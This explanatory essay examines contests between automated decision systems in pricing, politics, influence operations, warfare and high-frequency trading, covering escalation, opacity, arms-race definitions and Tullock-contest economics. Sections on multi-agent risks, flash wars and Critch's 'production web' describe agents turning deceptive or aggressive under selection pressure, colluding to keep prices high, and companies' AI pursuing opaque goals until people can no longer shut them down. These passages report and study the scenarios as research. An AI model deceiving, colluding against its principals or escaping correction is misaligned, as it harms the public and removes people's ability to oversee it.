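# When AI systems compete with each other: speed, opacity and human control in business, politics and influence campaigns

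## How contests between automated decision systems work

Companies, public bodies, political campaigns and propagandists increasingly let software make decisions for them. When rivals in a market or a dispute both do this, their programs react to each other, often when nobody on either side is watching. Such contests are older than today's AI. One of the best documented, from 2011, involved two booksellers whose programs used simple arithmetic.

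### A textbook for $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology by Peter Lawrence, for more than a million dollars each. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen kept reloading the page until he found the pattern, which he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival called bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

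Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book, and that it was relying on its much longer record of satisfied customers to advertise a copy at a higher price, planning to buy profnath's if an order came in.

Each full round applies both rules, which multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. After n rounds, a price that began at P is therefore P × 1.2684ⁿ. Nobody recorded the starting price, but if it was $50, the price passes $23.7 million on the 55th round, less than two months at one round a day. The price would have looked harmless for most of that time. The book costs under $6,000 after 20 rounds and about $675,000 after 40, and the last 15 rounds add about $23 million.

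The observed prices fit the formula closely. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the more expensive copy's price on the day of discovery as $2,198,177.95. Two rounds of the formula raise that to $3,536,675, the price Eisen saw at the end of the next day, and ten rounds raise it to within about $50 of the peak on 18 April.

On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*). Somebody had corrected the price but apparently had not changed the rule that set it.

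The price exploded because the two sellers' factors multiplied to more than one. Had both sellers undercut each other at 0.9983, the price would have fallen by a third of a percent a round and taken about 200 rounds to halve. Neither seller could tell from its own rule whether the price would rise or fall. Sellers could buy undercutting rules at the time. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, relays a *Financial Times* report that outside software let Amazon sellers keep their prices always, say, $1 below a rival's.

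### The basic terms

Each seller's program was an *automated decision-maker*, which is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The sellers were the *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf the programs acted. They had *delegated* their pricing, meaning they handed the decision to a system instead of taking its advice. If a program had instead emailed a suggested price to an employee each morning, the employee would have seen the $6,000 price a month before it reached $23 million.

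The daily exchange of prices was a *feedback loop*. In such a loop, a rival reacts to a system's output, and that reaction becomes the system's new input, which amplifies or dampens its next output. Here the loop amplified the book's prices, leading to *escalation*, a rise in speed, volume or severity in which each side's move provokes a stronger reply. In other contests, the number of documents filed or the pace of trading may escalate.

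*Human oversight* is a person's ability to notice, understand and change an automated decision in time to matter. The booksellers could have understood and changed their prices, but they did not notice them climbing. They also lacked a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts activity automatically when a set limit is crossed. A ceiling of $500 would have stopped a climb from $50 on the tenth round. The lapse did little damage because no reasonable buyer would pay such a price. In *tacit collusion*, by contrast, rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, and customers pay them.

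An *AI agent*, in the current sense, is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for example by sending messages or making purchases. Neither bookselling program was one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes the usual design. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, plans a step, surrounding software carries it out, and the model receives the outcome and plans again. Such a system can switch strategy when a rival responds, whereas Profnath's program could only multiply its rival's price.

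Agents of this sort still play a small part in these contests. Reid and colleagues conclude from consultations with industry that in mid-2026 companies mostly used their agents for internal work that staff could check, or for narrow customer-facing tasks with strict limits. Consumers' own agents had begun to appear as "users" of those services. The contests already running at full speed use narrower software. Advertisers' and publishers' programs bid against each other in auctions that clear in milliseconds, and Tesla's Autobidder handles electricity trading for a large battery in South Australia. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect agents that adapt while in use to have a competitive edge over systems that wait for a human, and to meet more often as people deploy more of them.

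### What nobody can see

*Opacity* is the difficulty of seeing what a system did, why it did it, or what resulted from its contest with other systems. These three problems need different remedies.

Some systems may be impossible to explain. Language models and other neural networks get their behaviour from huge numbers of learned settings instead of written rules. They are opaque "in practice and in principle", according to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026). Even if an insurer published every setting, a patient would not learn why the model had turned down a particular bill.

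*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes strategic opacity, or deliberate secrecy, from inherent opacity. Secrecy is useful in a contest because rivals can exploit a system they can predict. Once Eisen could predict two sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, he and the people he talked to began thinking of ways to take advantage of this. A firm that hides its pricing rule may be hiding misconduct, or it may only be keeping its rivals from exploiting the rule. Forcing disclosure therefore has a drawback even when the firm has done nothing wrong.

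The remaining problem is that nobody observes the whole interaction. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-organisational opacity". Each organisation's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary, so no one holds the full sequence of events unless someone builds shared records. In the case of the fly book, both rules were one line of arithmetic and both prices were public. A perfect explanation of either program would still have looked reassuring, because the fault, which a customer found, lay in how the two rules interacted.

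This third problem gets much less attention than the other two, and is arguably the most specific to contests. Better tools for explaining a single model do not help with it. Someone has to be able to observe both sides, which in practice means an exchange, a platform or a regulator.

### What the two sides are fighting over

Some of the military language used to describe contests between automated decision systems is misleading. It helps to ask what each side could gain and who can intervene.

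Businesses contest prices, contract terms and claims, such as a hospital's demand for payment from an insurer. Their interests partly overlap, since a buyer and a seller who fail to agree both lose the deal. They also share a legal system, so a court can undo a bad contract and a regulator can order both parties to change their software. However, Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has committed the party it represents to a deal with another organisation, that party cannot reverse it alone, and every remedy is only as fast as people or the legal process can act.

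Political campaigns compete for votes, influence over the official record of public opinion, and the attention of the people who govern. When a government agency invites public comments on a draft rule, its staff have limited time to read them. A campaign can therefore gain an advantage without persuading anyone, by submitting so many comments that staff don't get to the other side's. Elections and comment periods end on set dates, and the losers remain citizens who can try again, whereas a defeated army may not get another chance.

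An *influence operation* is an organised and usually concealed effort to change what a population believes or does. The two sides compete to influence people who never agreed to take part, and neither side can measure its success. An operator may flood a network with posts without knowing whether they changed a single reader's mind, and the defenders may not know either. This contest is the closest of these to war, because the sponsor is sometimes a foreign government beyond the reach of any court the two sides share. Unlike in war, however, both sides usually operate on a platform owned by someone else, who can delete their accounts.

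### Whether "arms race" is the right term

In international relations, "arms race" has a fairly strict meaning. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which the military spending of two or more nations grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. The nations must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms-race growth at above 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25. The naval contest between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear contest between the United States and the Soviet Union both qualify.

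Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues that military AI does not meet this test for an arms race. The United States and China are arguably the right sort of rivals, but spending was too low. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Scharre adds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, rather than a weapon, and that an army can modernise without being in an arms race. He held to this view in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that AI took about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and that the real contest was over which military could learn to use it well.

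For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and a joint command network and $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which had received $225.9 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026). The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, about 44 percent more than in 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. Growth on that scale would easily clear Wallace's threshold if the requests were funded. However, all but about $1 billion of the autonomous warfare group's money depends on a special budget bill. In September, Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026) judged that the bill looked increasingly likely to fail. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers,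 2026) reported that its passage was still in doubt in late October.

Wallace's definition also requires a second country whose spending rises for the same reason, and an American budget cannot show that. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that arms race dynamics in military AI are already observable. They cite countries that test AI in regional wars and share what they learn. This is evidence of rivalry, but it does not show whether spending meets Wallace's definition. Scharre's objection is weaker than it was in 2021, but it still holds under the strict definition.

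Scharre describes a security dilemma rather than an arms race: the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they take the same steps. This is the more useful part of his article for readers interested in prices or propaganda. His main example is speed. If one side's machines decide faster, even if they decide badly, the other side feels pressure to automate too, and both may end up with less control than before. Scharre accepts that this is an arms race in the biologists' sense, where predator and prey each grow faster or better armed in response to the other and neither pulls ahead.

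In business and politics, *arms race* applies in that looser sense, meaning a contest in which each side keeps adding capability because the other does, so that neither gains a lasting lead. It requires no weapons or minimum rate of spending. Unlike in war, an outside authority can sometimes call a halt. Scharre points out that regulators imposed circuit breakers on every trader at once after flash crashes, such as the one that hit American share prices in 2010, while states at war have no regulator to do that.

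### Where such contests can lead

The outcome people fear most is runaway escalation, in which speed, volume or severity keeps rising until nobody can follow the contest or correct it. The book listing escalated in this way but wasn't dangerous, because one seller could end it by typing in a new price. Escalation would be more serious where no single party could stop it, or where the harm was done before anyone checked.

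A contest can also settle into a costly stalemate, in which each side's software improvements cancel out the other's and both keep paying. This is harder to spot than a crash because nothing visibly breaks. The signs are rising spending and volume with no change in who wins.

The third possibility is adaptation, in which the rivals, or somebody with authority over them, change the rules to dampen the loop, for example with a price ceiling, a trading halt, a shared log or a limit on filings. Automation itself may help if agents make agreements easier to reach. These outcomes can follow one another in a single market, and a correction that leaves the underlying rules in place may not last. The booksellers' correction lasted less than a week. Adaptation may also get harder the longer it is delayed. Reid and colleagues expect that monitoring and circuit breakers covering whole populations of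 agents will be cheaper to build while open networks of agents are still forming, and expensive or impossible to add once those networks operate at scale.

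## The case that competition will outrun human control

In the strongest version of the argument that these contests will escalate, every company, campaign or army makes a sensible choice at each step, and people still lose the ability to follow or correct what their systems do. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being careless or malicious.

### The argument

1. Automating a decision gives an advantage, because software acts faster and more often than staff can, at lower cost.
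2. Rivals that don't automate lose customers, votes or battles, so they automate too.
3. Once every side has automated, a side that waits for a person to approve each action is the slowest.
4. Each side therefore drops the approval or reduces it to a formality, even if all of them would prefer that everybody kept it.
5. The systems now mostly react to one another. They adapt as they go, and together they behave in ways that nobody tested.
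6. When the combination goes wrong, the damage spreads before people can notice it, understand it and intervene.

Faster software clearly has an advantage in share trading, where no person can act within milliseconds. For AI agents in general, that advantage is still mostly a forecast, and some evidence favours letting a person steer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents that a person could steer did better than fully autonomous ones. But those agents were helping users with tasks, not competing, and competition may reward speed more than quality.

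Requiring human approval almost always slows an agent down. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each decision gets through 960 in an eight-hour day, while an agent that acts once a second makes 28,800, so checking them all would take 30 reviewers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), oversight on that scale can undermine the main reason for deploying an agent, its ability to work on its own.

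The argument assumes that rivals will respond by dropping human approval. A company could instead keep people on its few largest decisions and automate the rest, so the argument holds only if speed is an advantage even when the stakes are high. But approval can fail even where companies keep it. Reid and colleagues describe "oversight saturation", in which reviewers trust the software too readily, tire of repeated requests and start to approve by reflex. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI also weakens the mental skills that oversight requires.

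The last two steps have been partly observed. Hammond and colleagues reported in February 2025 that developers tested their AI systems in isolation, although the systems would soon interact with each other. Stock markets have already had failures too fast for people to stop, such as the 2010 flash crash. The claim that slower and less tightly connected markets can fail in the same way is an extrapolation.

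### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the most detailed account of what could go wrong when AI agents interact. It sorts failures into three kinds according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal and still fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

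*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one side without being worse for the other. Most lawsuits and wars are examples, since the parties could have agreed to the eventual result without fighting. *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate, for example by keeping prices high, even though people want them to compete.

Business and political rivals mostly face conflict and collusion, the problems that better technology is least likely to help with. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating, but they warn that more capable agents may produce worse outcomes when their goals clash.

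They also list seven risk factors that make failures more likely, four of which matter most for escalation.

*Selection pressures* determine which systems spread, because developers and users keep the agents that win and discard the others. If deceptive or aggressive agents win more often, they become common even though nobody asked for those traits. The danger is greatest when developers judge agents by how they do relative to rivals, because one agent's loss then counts as another's gain.

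*Destabilising dynamics* arise because each agent, as it learns, changes the problem the others face. In Q-learning, a program gradually estimates how much reward each action brings. A program learning alone this way will find the best strategy under modest conditions, but several learning together can cycle through strategies without ever settling. This can disrupt even carefully designed markets, such as second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders in these auctions do best to offer exactly what the item is worth to them, but Hammond and colleagues cite work showing that automated bidders may fail to settle on those bids.

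In theory, chaos also becomes more common as the number of learning agents grows. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to wildly different results, which makes prediction practically impossible. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems. Chaos is mathematically possible, but that doesn't prove that real markets full of AI agents will become chaotic.

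*Information asymmetries* are differences in what each side knows. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for an item and a buyer would pay up to $60, but neither knows the other's limit. If the seller demands $65, hoping the buyer will pay that much, the sale fails even though any price between $40 and $60 would have suited both. A more capable AI agent still has to weigh a better price against the risk of refusal, so general progress in AI may not solve the problem.

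*Commitment problems* arise when one side cannot make the other believe its promises or threats. A threat is more believable if nobody can call it off, so principals have a reason to remove people from a decision even when there is plenty of time for a person to make it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were out of action. Its builders meant it as a deterrent, but once triggered it would have left little chance to call off the launch.

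This is a list of dangers, without estimates of how often they will occur. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they "almost entirely neglect" the possible benefits, which include help with cooperation and a wider spread of AI's gains. They also mention that AI could settle conflicts by searching through more possible compromises than people can, or by monitoring whether each side keeps its word.

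### Why loyal agents can still fight

AI researchers call an agent *aligned* if it acts according to the values and preferences of the person or organization it works for. Much safety research aims at this, and it would prevent many accidents. But an agent that loyally serves one side will also act for that side in its conflicts with others. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) gives the examples of agents that polish job applications or buy tickets for popular events. These agents help their users by putting other applicants and buyers at a disadvantage.

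AI agents that do what their users ask can even produce a result that none of those users wants. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If a thousand assistants do this, every restaurant looks full and then loses most of its bookings. A user who tells the assistant to book only one table may not get one. A booking deposit would help, but making the assistants more obedient would not, because they are already following their users' instructions.

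A capable and loyal agent may well see this coming, warn its user and strike a deal with the other agents, since Hammond and colleagues think that contests in which one side can gain only at the other's expense are relatively rare. But a deal requires the agents to reveal enough about their goals and to trust each other to keep to it, and aligning each agent with its own user doesn't ensure either.

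### The rivalry coefficient

The steps from automation to dropped safeguards resemble a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express such a race between two economies, i and j, as

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

Here Uᵢ is the security of economy i, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the shares of tasks, from 0 to 1, that AI agents can do more cheaply than human workers in each economy. The rivalry coefficient ψ (psi) measures how much one side's capability reduces the other's security. If ψ is 0, a rival's gain has no effect, and if ψ is 1, it cancels an equal gain at home.

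Another symbol, τ (tau), stands for alignment and also runs from 0 to 1. Catalini and colleagues assume that raising τ slows the growth of m, so a side that pauses to improve safety falls behind. They conclude that

τ*(Nash) < τ*(Global)

The asterisk marks the level of alignment that the sides choose. "Nash" refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given the other's choice, and "Global" refers to the level that would be best for everyone. Competition therefore leaves alignment below that level.

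The security equation alone does not produce this result. Each side controls only its own m, so it has the same reason to raise it whatever the value of ψ. When ψ is below 1, both sides gain if they raise m equally, so there is a dilemma only if racing also does some harm. Catalini and colleagues include the harm from unchecked, misaligned AI work elsewhere in their model, but they leave it out of the security equation because rivals fear defeat now more than misalignment later.

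A made-up example shows how the pieces fit together. Let a careful side reach m = 0.5 and a racing side reach 0.7, with ψ at 0.5. Suppose that each racer also does 0.08 of damage to both sides. One side's payoffs are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This side is careful | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| This side races | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Racing yields 0.12 more whatever the rival does, so both race and get 0.19 each instead of the 0.25 they would get if both were careful. This loss depends on rivalry, because with ψ below 0.2, racing would leave both sides better off than caution, despite the damage. The example has an easy remedy, since a fine of more than 0.12 on racers would make caution the better choice for both.

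Nobody has measured ψ for rivals who use AI in business or politics. It is presumably close to 1 for two candidates in an election, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and lower for companies in a growing market. The assumption that safety slows progress also needs checking case by case, since a sensible price ceiling, for example, does not slow down a pricing program.

### Flash wars

Paul Scharre applies the argument to armies, which no regulator can fine or pause. In a 2018 article from the think tank CNAS, Scharre warned of a "flash war", by analogy with flash crashes, in which the two sides' systems interact too quickly for commanders to control the escalation. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre also asked how anyone could end a war happening at superhuman speed, and said there were no good answers yet.

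Keeping a person in the decision may not be enough to preserve human control. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, describes two versions of a flash war in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one, each country's detection system retaliates automatically against any attack it perceives, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, officers watch the screens under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. The same malfunction has the same result, because the officers only carry out their orders.

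Human operators have sometimes caught a machine's mistake and sometimes missed it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an American missile defence system targeted a British plane. Its operators had a minute to override it, as Hammond and colleagues recount, but they trusted the system, and both people on board died. A minute may have been too little time to find a reason to doubt it.

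A flash war also requires decisions to be the slowest part of the fight. If missiles take half an hour to arrive, deciding in a millisecond rather than a minute saves little time. Faster decisions matter more for cyberattacks and propaganda, which arrive almost at once. Price changes and legal filings also travel instantly, so they could escalate out of control more easily than many weapons, although the damage is far easier to reverse.

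Governments could prepare for accidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. This might keep one side from mistaking the other's malfunction for an attack, though it would not slow the systems down.

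### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control over years, without a crash. Critch illustrates this with a scenario called the "production web". Software companies sell management assistants that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers soon let the software run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones trade increasingly with each other and adopt digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people realise that the companies are not working towards human survival, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

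Critch retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or banks keeping up by automating themselves. In a fast version, automated organisations are doing business with almost every major company within 150 days. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives it. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since anyone can lead and the others keep going if one person wanders off. Shutting down or fixing one company's AI would therefore achieve little, because a competitor would take that company's place. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving individual systems.

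If each company's AI served its shareholders faithfully, it would be unlikely to let them suffocate. Critch partly addresses this problem in the production web story by giving the companies opaque goals, formed in training, that only loosely match what their owners want. That makes the story a weaker example of harm from perfectly loyal agents. A defender could answer that boards would knowingly accept looser supervision, because a company whose board insisted on regular checks would lose to one whose board didn't.

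The cost of those checks is therefore crucial. Imagine two companies that earn the same return on investment. One reinvests all its profits and grows 100-fold. If its rival spends 5 percent of its profits on human supervision and reinvests the rest, it grows 79-fold over the same period. If supervision takes half of the profits, the rival grows only 10-fold. Companies can probably live with the smaller handicap, and governments could impose it on every company. But where the fastest competitor takes all the gains, as in some kinds of trading, even a tiny delay may be ruinous.

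Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a broader case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that even without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI, ordinary trends and incentives could erode human influence over society's main systems until the result is an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Employers and governments listen to people partly because they need people's work and taxes. People whose work is no longer needed would lose some of that leverage along with their wages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which widespread AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities.

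On this path, people would lose control without any single event marking the loss. The early stages would look much like ordinary economic growth, which makes the danger easy to miss and the theory hard to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. This objection is weaker against the argument about competition, because rivals could keep handing more decisions to existing systems even if AI stopped improving. A pause would still give regulators time to catch up.

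## The case that rivals will spend more and gain nothing

One view is that contests between automated systems usually end in a costly stalemate. Many may never lead to a crash or a loss of human control.

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for this view in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026). They see arms races in dozens of fields. Researchers flood academic journals with AI-generated papers, and the journals turn to AI to help review them. Brazil's courts started using AI to sort cases, then received a growing number filed with AI's help. Citizens use AI to write to government agencies, and the agencies use AI to read the letters.

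In each field, everyone has a reason to use AI against their rivals and, without new regulation, is free to do so. Schneier and Sanders therefore call the race "inevitable". They expect any lead to be temporary, presumably because rivals can buy the same tools. They add that the companies selling AI profit whichever side is winning.

"Inevitable" is too strong a word for a race that depends on the absence of regulation, and they themselves recommend antitrust law and public alternatives to corporate AI. They also see some good in these contests, since people who face an AI can use one themselves. But even a temporary lead can do harm. If an agency uses AI to dismiss thousands of letters, the people who wrote them lose their say on that decision, even if they have better tools the next time.

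Some institutions cope, at least for a while. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. It later reopened, and its editors say they can now separate human stories from machine-written ones well enough. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, say nobody knows how long this will work. They also think there is no simple way to tell whether AI's benefits will outweigh its harms.

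### A dispute over $1,000

A simple economic model of such races is the *Tullock contest*, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Rivals spend effort to win a prize, and in the basic version each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose a customer and a company disagree about a $1,000 claim, and each can send letters to an arbitrator. If the company sends six letters and the customer sends four, the company has a 60 percent chance of winning.

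Let V be the sum in dispute. One side sends x letters at a cost of a dollars each, and the other sends y letters at b dollars each. The first side can expect to gain

V × x/(x + y) − ax

Another letter is worth sending as long as it adds more to the expected winnings than it costs. By calculus, a small increase in x adds Vy/(x + y)² per letter, so the first side stops when

Vy/(x + y)² = a

By the same reasoning, the second side stops when Vx/(x + y)² = b. Dividing one equation by the other gives ax = by, which means that both sides spend the same amount even if one pays far less per letter. The side with the cheaper letters simply gets more of them for its money. Solving for the first side gives:

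- letters sent: Vb/(a + b)²
- chance of winning: b/(a + b)
- expected net gain: V × b²/(a + b)²

Now suppose that a letter costs $50 when a person writes it and $5 when software does. The model allows fractions of a letter.

| | Letters sent | Spending per side | Net gain | Letters to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side automates | 5 and 5 | $250 | $250 and $250 | 10 |
| One side automates | 16.5 and 1.7 | $83 | $826 and $8 | 18 |
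| Both sides automate | 50 and 50 | $250 | $250 and $250 | 100 |

The first side to automate more than triples its gain. The other side then has a strong reason to do the same, and once it does, both are back at $250. The only lasting change is that the arbitrator has ten times as many letters to read. At ten minutes a letter, that takes almost 17 hours instead of less than two, so the arbitrator will probably want to use AI too.

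So far, the only charge for the software has been $5 a letter. If the seller also charges a flat fee for each dispute, a side whose rival has the software will pay up to $242, because it nets $250 with the software and $8 without it. If the fee is $200, both sides buy, and each is left with $50 instead of $250. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the seller collects $400 in fees from a dispute over $1,000. The seller can charge that much only if it has little competition, because rival sellers would undercut the fee.

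### When automation raises the bill

Cheaper letters do not reduce total spending in this model as long as both sides have them. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* gives a general formula for the share of the prize that equal rivals spend on fighting over it. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) puts that share at

(1/γ) × (N − 1)/N

where N is the number of rivals and γ (gamma), which is at least 1, measures how steeply costs rise with effort. The price of a letter does not appear. If γ is 1, every letter costs the same as the last, so two rivals spend half the prize between them, as in the example. Ten rivals spend 90 percent of it.

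If γ is 2, sending twice as many letters costs four times as much. This may be roughly true of an office where staff are already busy and extra letters mean overtime or new recruits. Two rivals then spend only a quarter of the prize between them. Software doesn't need overtime, so automation could plausibly bring γ down towards 1 and double the waste. It could also increase N by making it worthwhile for more people to enter. Both changes affect total spending more than the price of a letter does.

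*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about young economists and other researchers who take assistant jobs in the hope of winning a place on a doctoral programme. In its model, AI makes each assistant more productive, but admission depends on how candidates compare with each other. They all adopt AI and have to achieve more just to keep their rank, so competition cancels out their gains. This result is also theoretical, though, and any contest that rewards only rank will tend to produce it.

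### What the model leaves out

A real letter may contain a receipt that settles the case, whereas a letter in a Tullock contest only improves its sender's odds. Schneier and Sanders point out that government agencies can easily dismiss general comments in favour of specific ones, which most people don't have time to write. AI can help people write specific comments, and the agency may then make a better decision. An arbitrator could also ignore repetition, and then nobody would gain by sending 50 letters.

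The claim that rivals gain nothing also assumes that they started out equal. A company with a stock of form letters might already pay $5 a letter, while its customer spends an evening worth $50 writing one. If AI cuts the customer's cost to $5 too, the customer's expected gain rises from $8 to $250. Total spending, which economists use to measure the waste in a contest, roughly triples from $165 to $500, but the customer now has an even chance of winning.

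The model also rules out the possibility that both sides agree not to compete or that one gives up. If neither side wrote, a single letter would win the whole $1,000, so somebody always writes. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) studies a more general version, in which rivals can value the prize differently and get different results from the same effort, and at least two of them still always take part. In real life, a customer who expects to net $8 may well give up, or the two sides could split the $1,000 without writing any letters.

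The economist Alex Dickson and colleagues report that volunteers in experimental Tullock contests routinely spend more than the theory predicts. The stakes in these experiments are small, though, and they expect people to spend less than predicted when the stakes are large, because each extra dollar then matters less to the winner. It isn't obvious which pattern a company's software would follow, but it presumably depends on what its owner tells it to maximise.

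AI might even remove some reasons to compete. Economists use the term *rent-seeking* for efforts to capture existing wealth instead of creating more. One old method is to withhold information that others need, and *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (2025) argues that this becomes less rewarding once AI makes information easy to find. But AI also makes it easier to produce false signals and manipulate opinion. In the paper's model, total rent-seeking can fall or stay high, depending on which effect is stronger.

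### A race measured in millionths of a second

The best measurements of such a race come from high-frequency trading, in which firms' computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Some of these firms post a price at which they will buy a share and a higher price at which they will sell it. They make their money from the gap between the two, the *spread*, which other investors pay to trade immediately.

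Posting a price is risky because news can make it out of date. If a firm offers a share at £10.00 and a public event raises its value to £10.05, the firm rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price. Traders call this race *latency arbitrage*.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the exchanges' rules. An exchange handles orders one at a time, so one firm always comes first, even if all of them see the news at the same instant and have identical equipment. When one of N equally fast firms has posted a price that the news makes outdated, it has only a one-in-N chance of cancelling before another firm trades at that price. It widens its spread to cover the expected loss, so ordinary investors pay for the race.

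Faster equipment improves a firm's chance of winning a trade but does not increase the total profit available, which depends on how often and how far prices jump. Budish and colleagues tested this on two investments that track the S&P 500 index of American shares: a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. When one price moves before the other, a trader can briefly profit by buying the cheaper investment and selling the more expensive one. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical window shrank from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the typical profit per opportunity barely changed.

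This is strong evidence for the waste argument. In most markets, rivals who chase the same profit compete it away, for example by offering customers lower prices. Here they competed only on speed, and the fastest still collected the profit. Budish and colleagues estimated the profit from this one pair of investments at about $75 million a year.

The cost of such races to a whole market was hard to measure because ordinary trading records leave out orders that arrive too late, which never change the list of available offers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) avoided this problem by using a full set of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including the error messages it sent to firms that were too slow. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the data, which contained about 2.2 billion messages and covered the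 350 largest companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two traders tried to act on the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second trader's message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. The longest gap allowed varied with the exchange's own delays and averaged about 200 millionths of a second.

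For a typical share among the 100 largest, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner beat the first loser by 79 millionths of a second on average, and most often by 5 to 10. In about 4 percent of races, the message that arrived second won because of small random delays inside the exchange. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day, but races accounted for 22 percent of the trading in these shares by value.

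The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races lost money when the researchers checked prices a second later. But there were about 71,000 races a day across the market. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that without these races, investors would pay 17 percent less for immediate trading, a saving of about 50p for someone who trades £10,000 of shares. They conclude that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about this cost, though it adds up for large investors.

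The total for Britain was about £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues applied the same rate to share trading worldwide and estimated a total of $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. The estimate is a rough extrapolation from one exchange over nine weeks. It doesn't account for differences between countries' markets and leaves out currencies, bonds and futures, where similar races take place.

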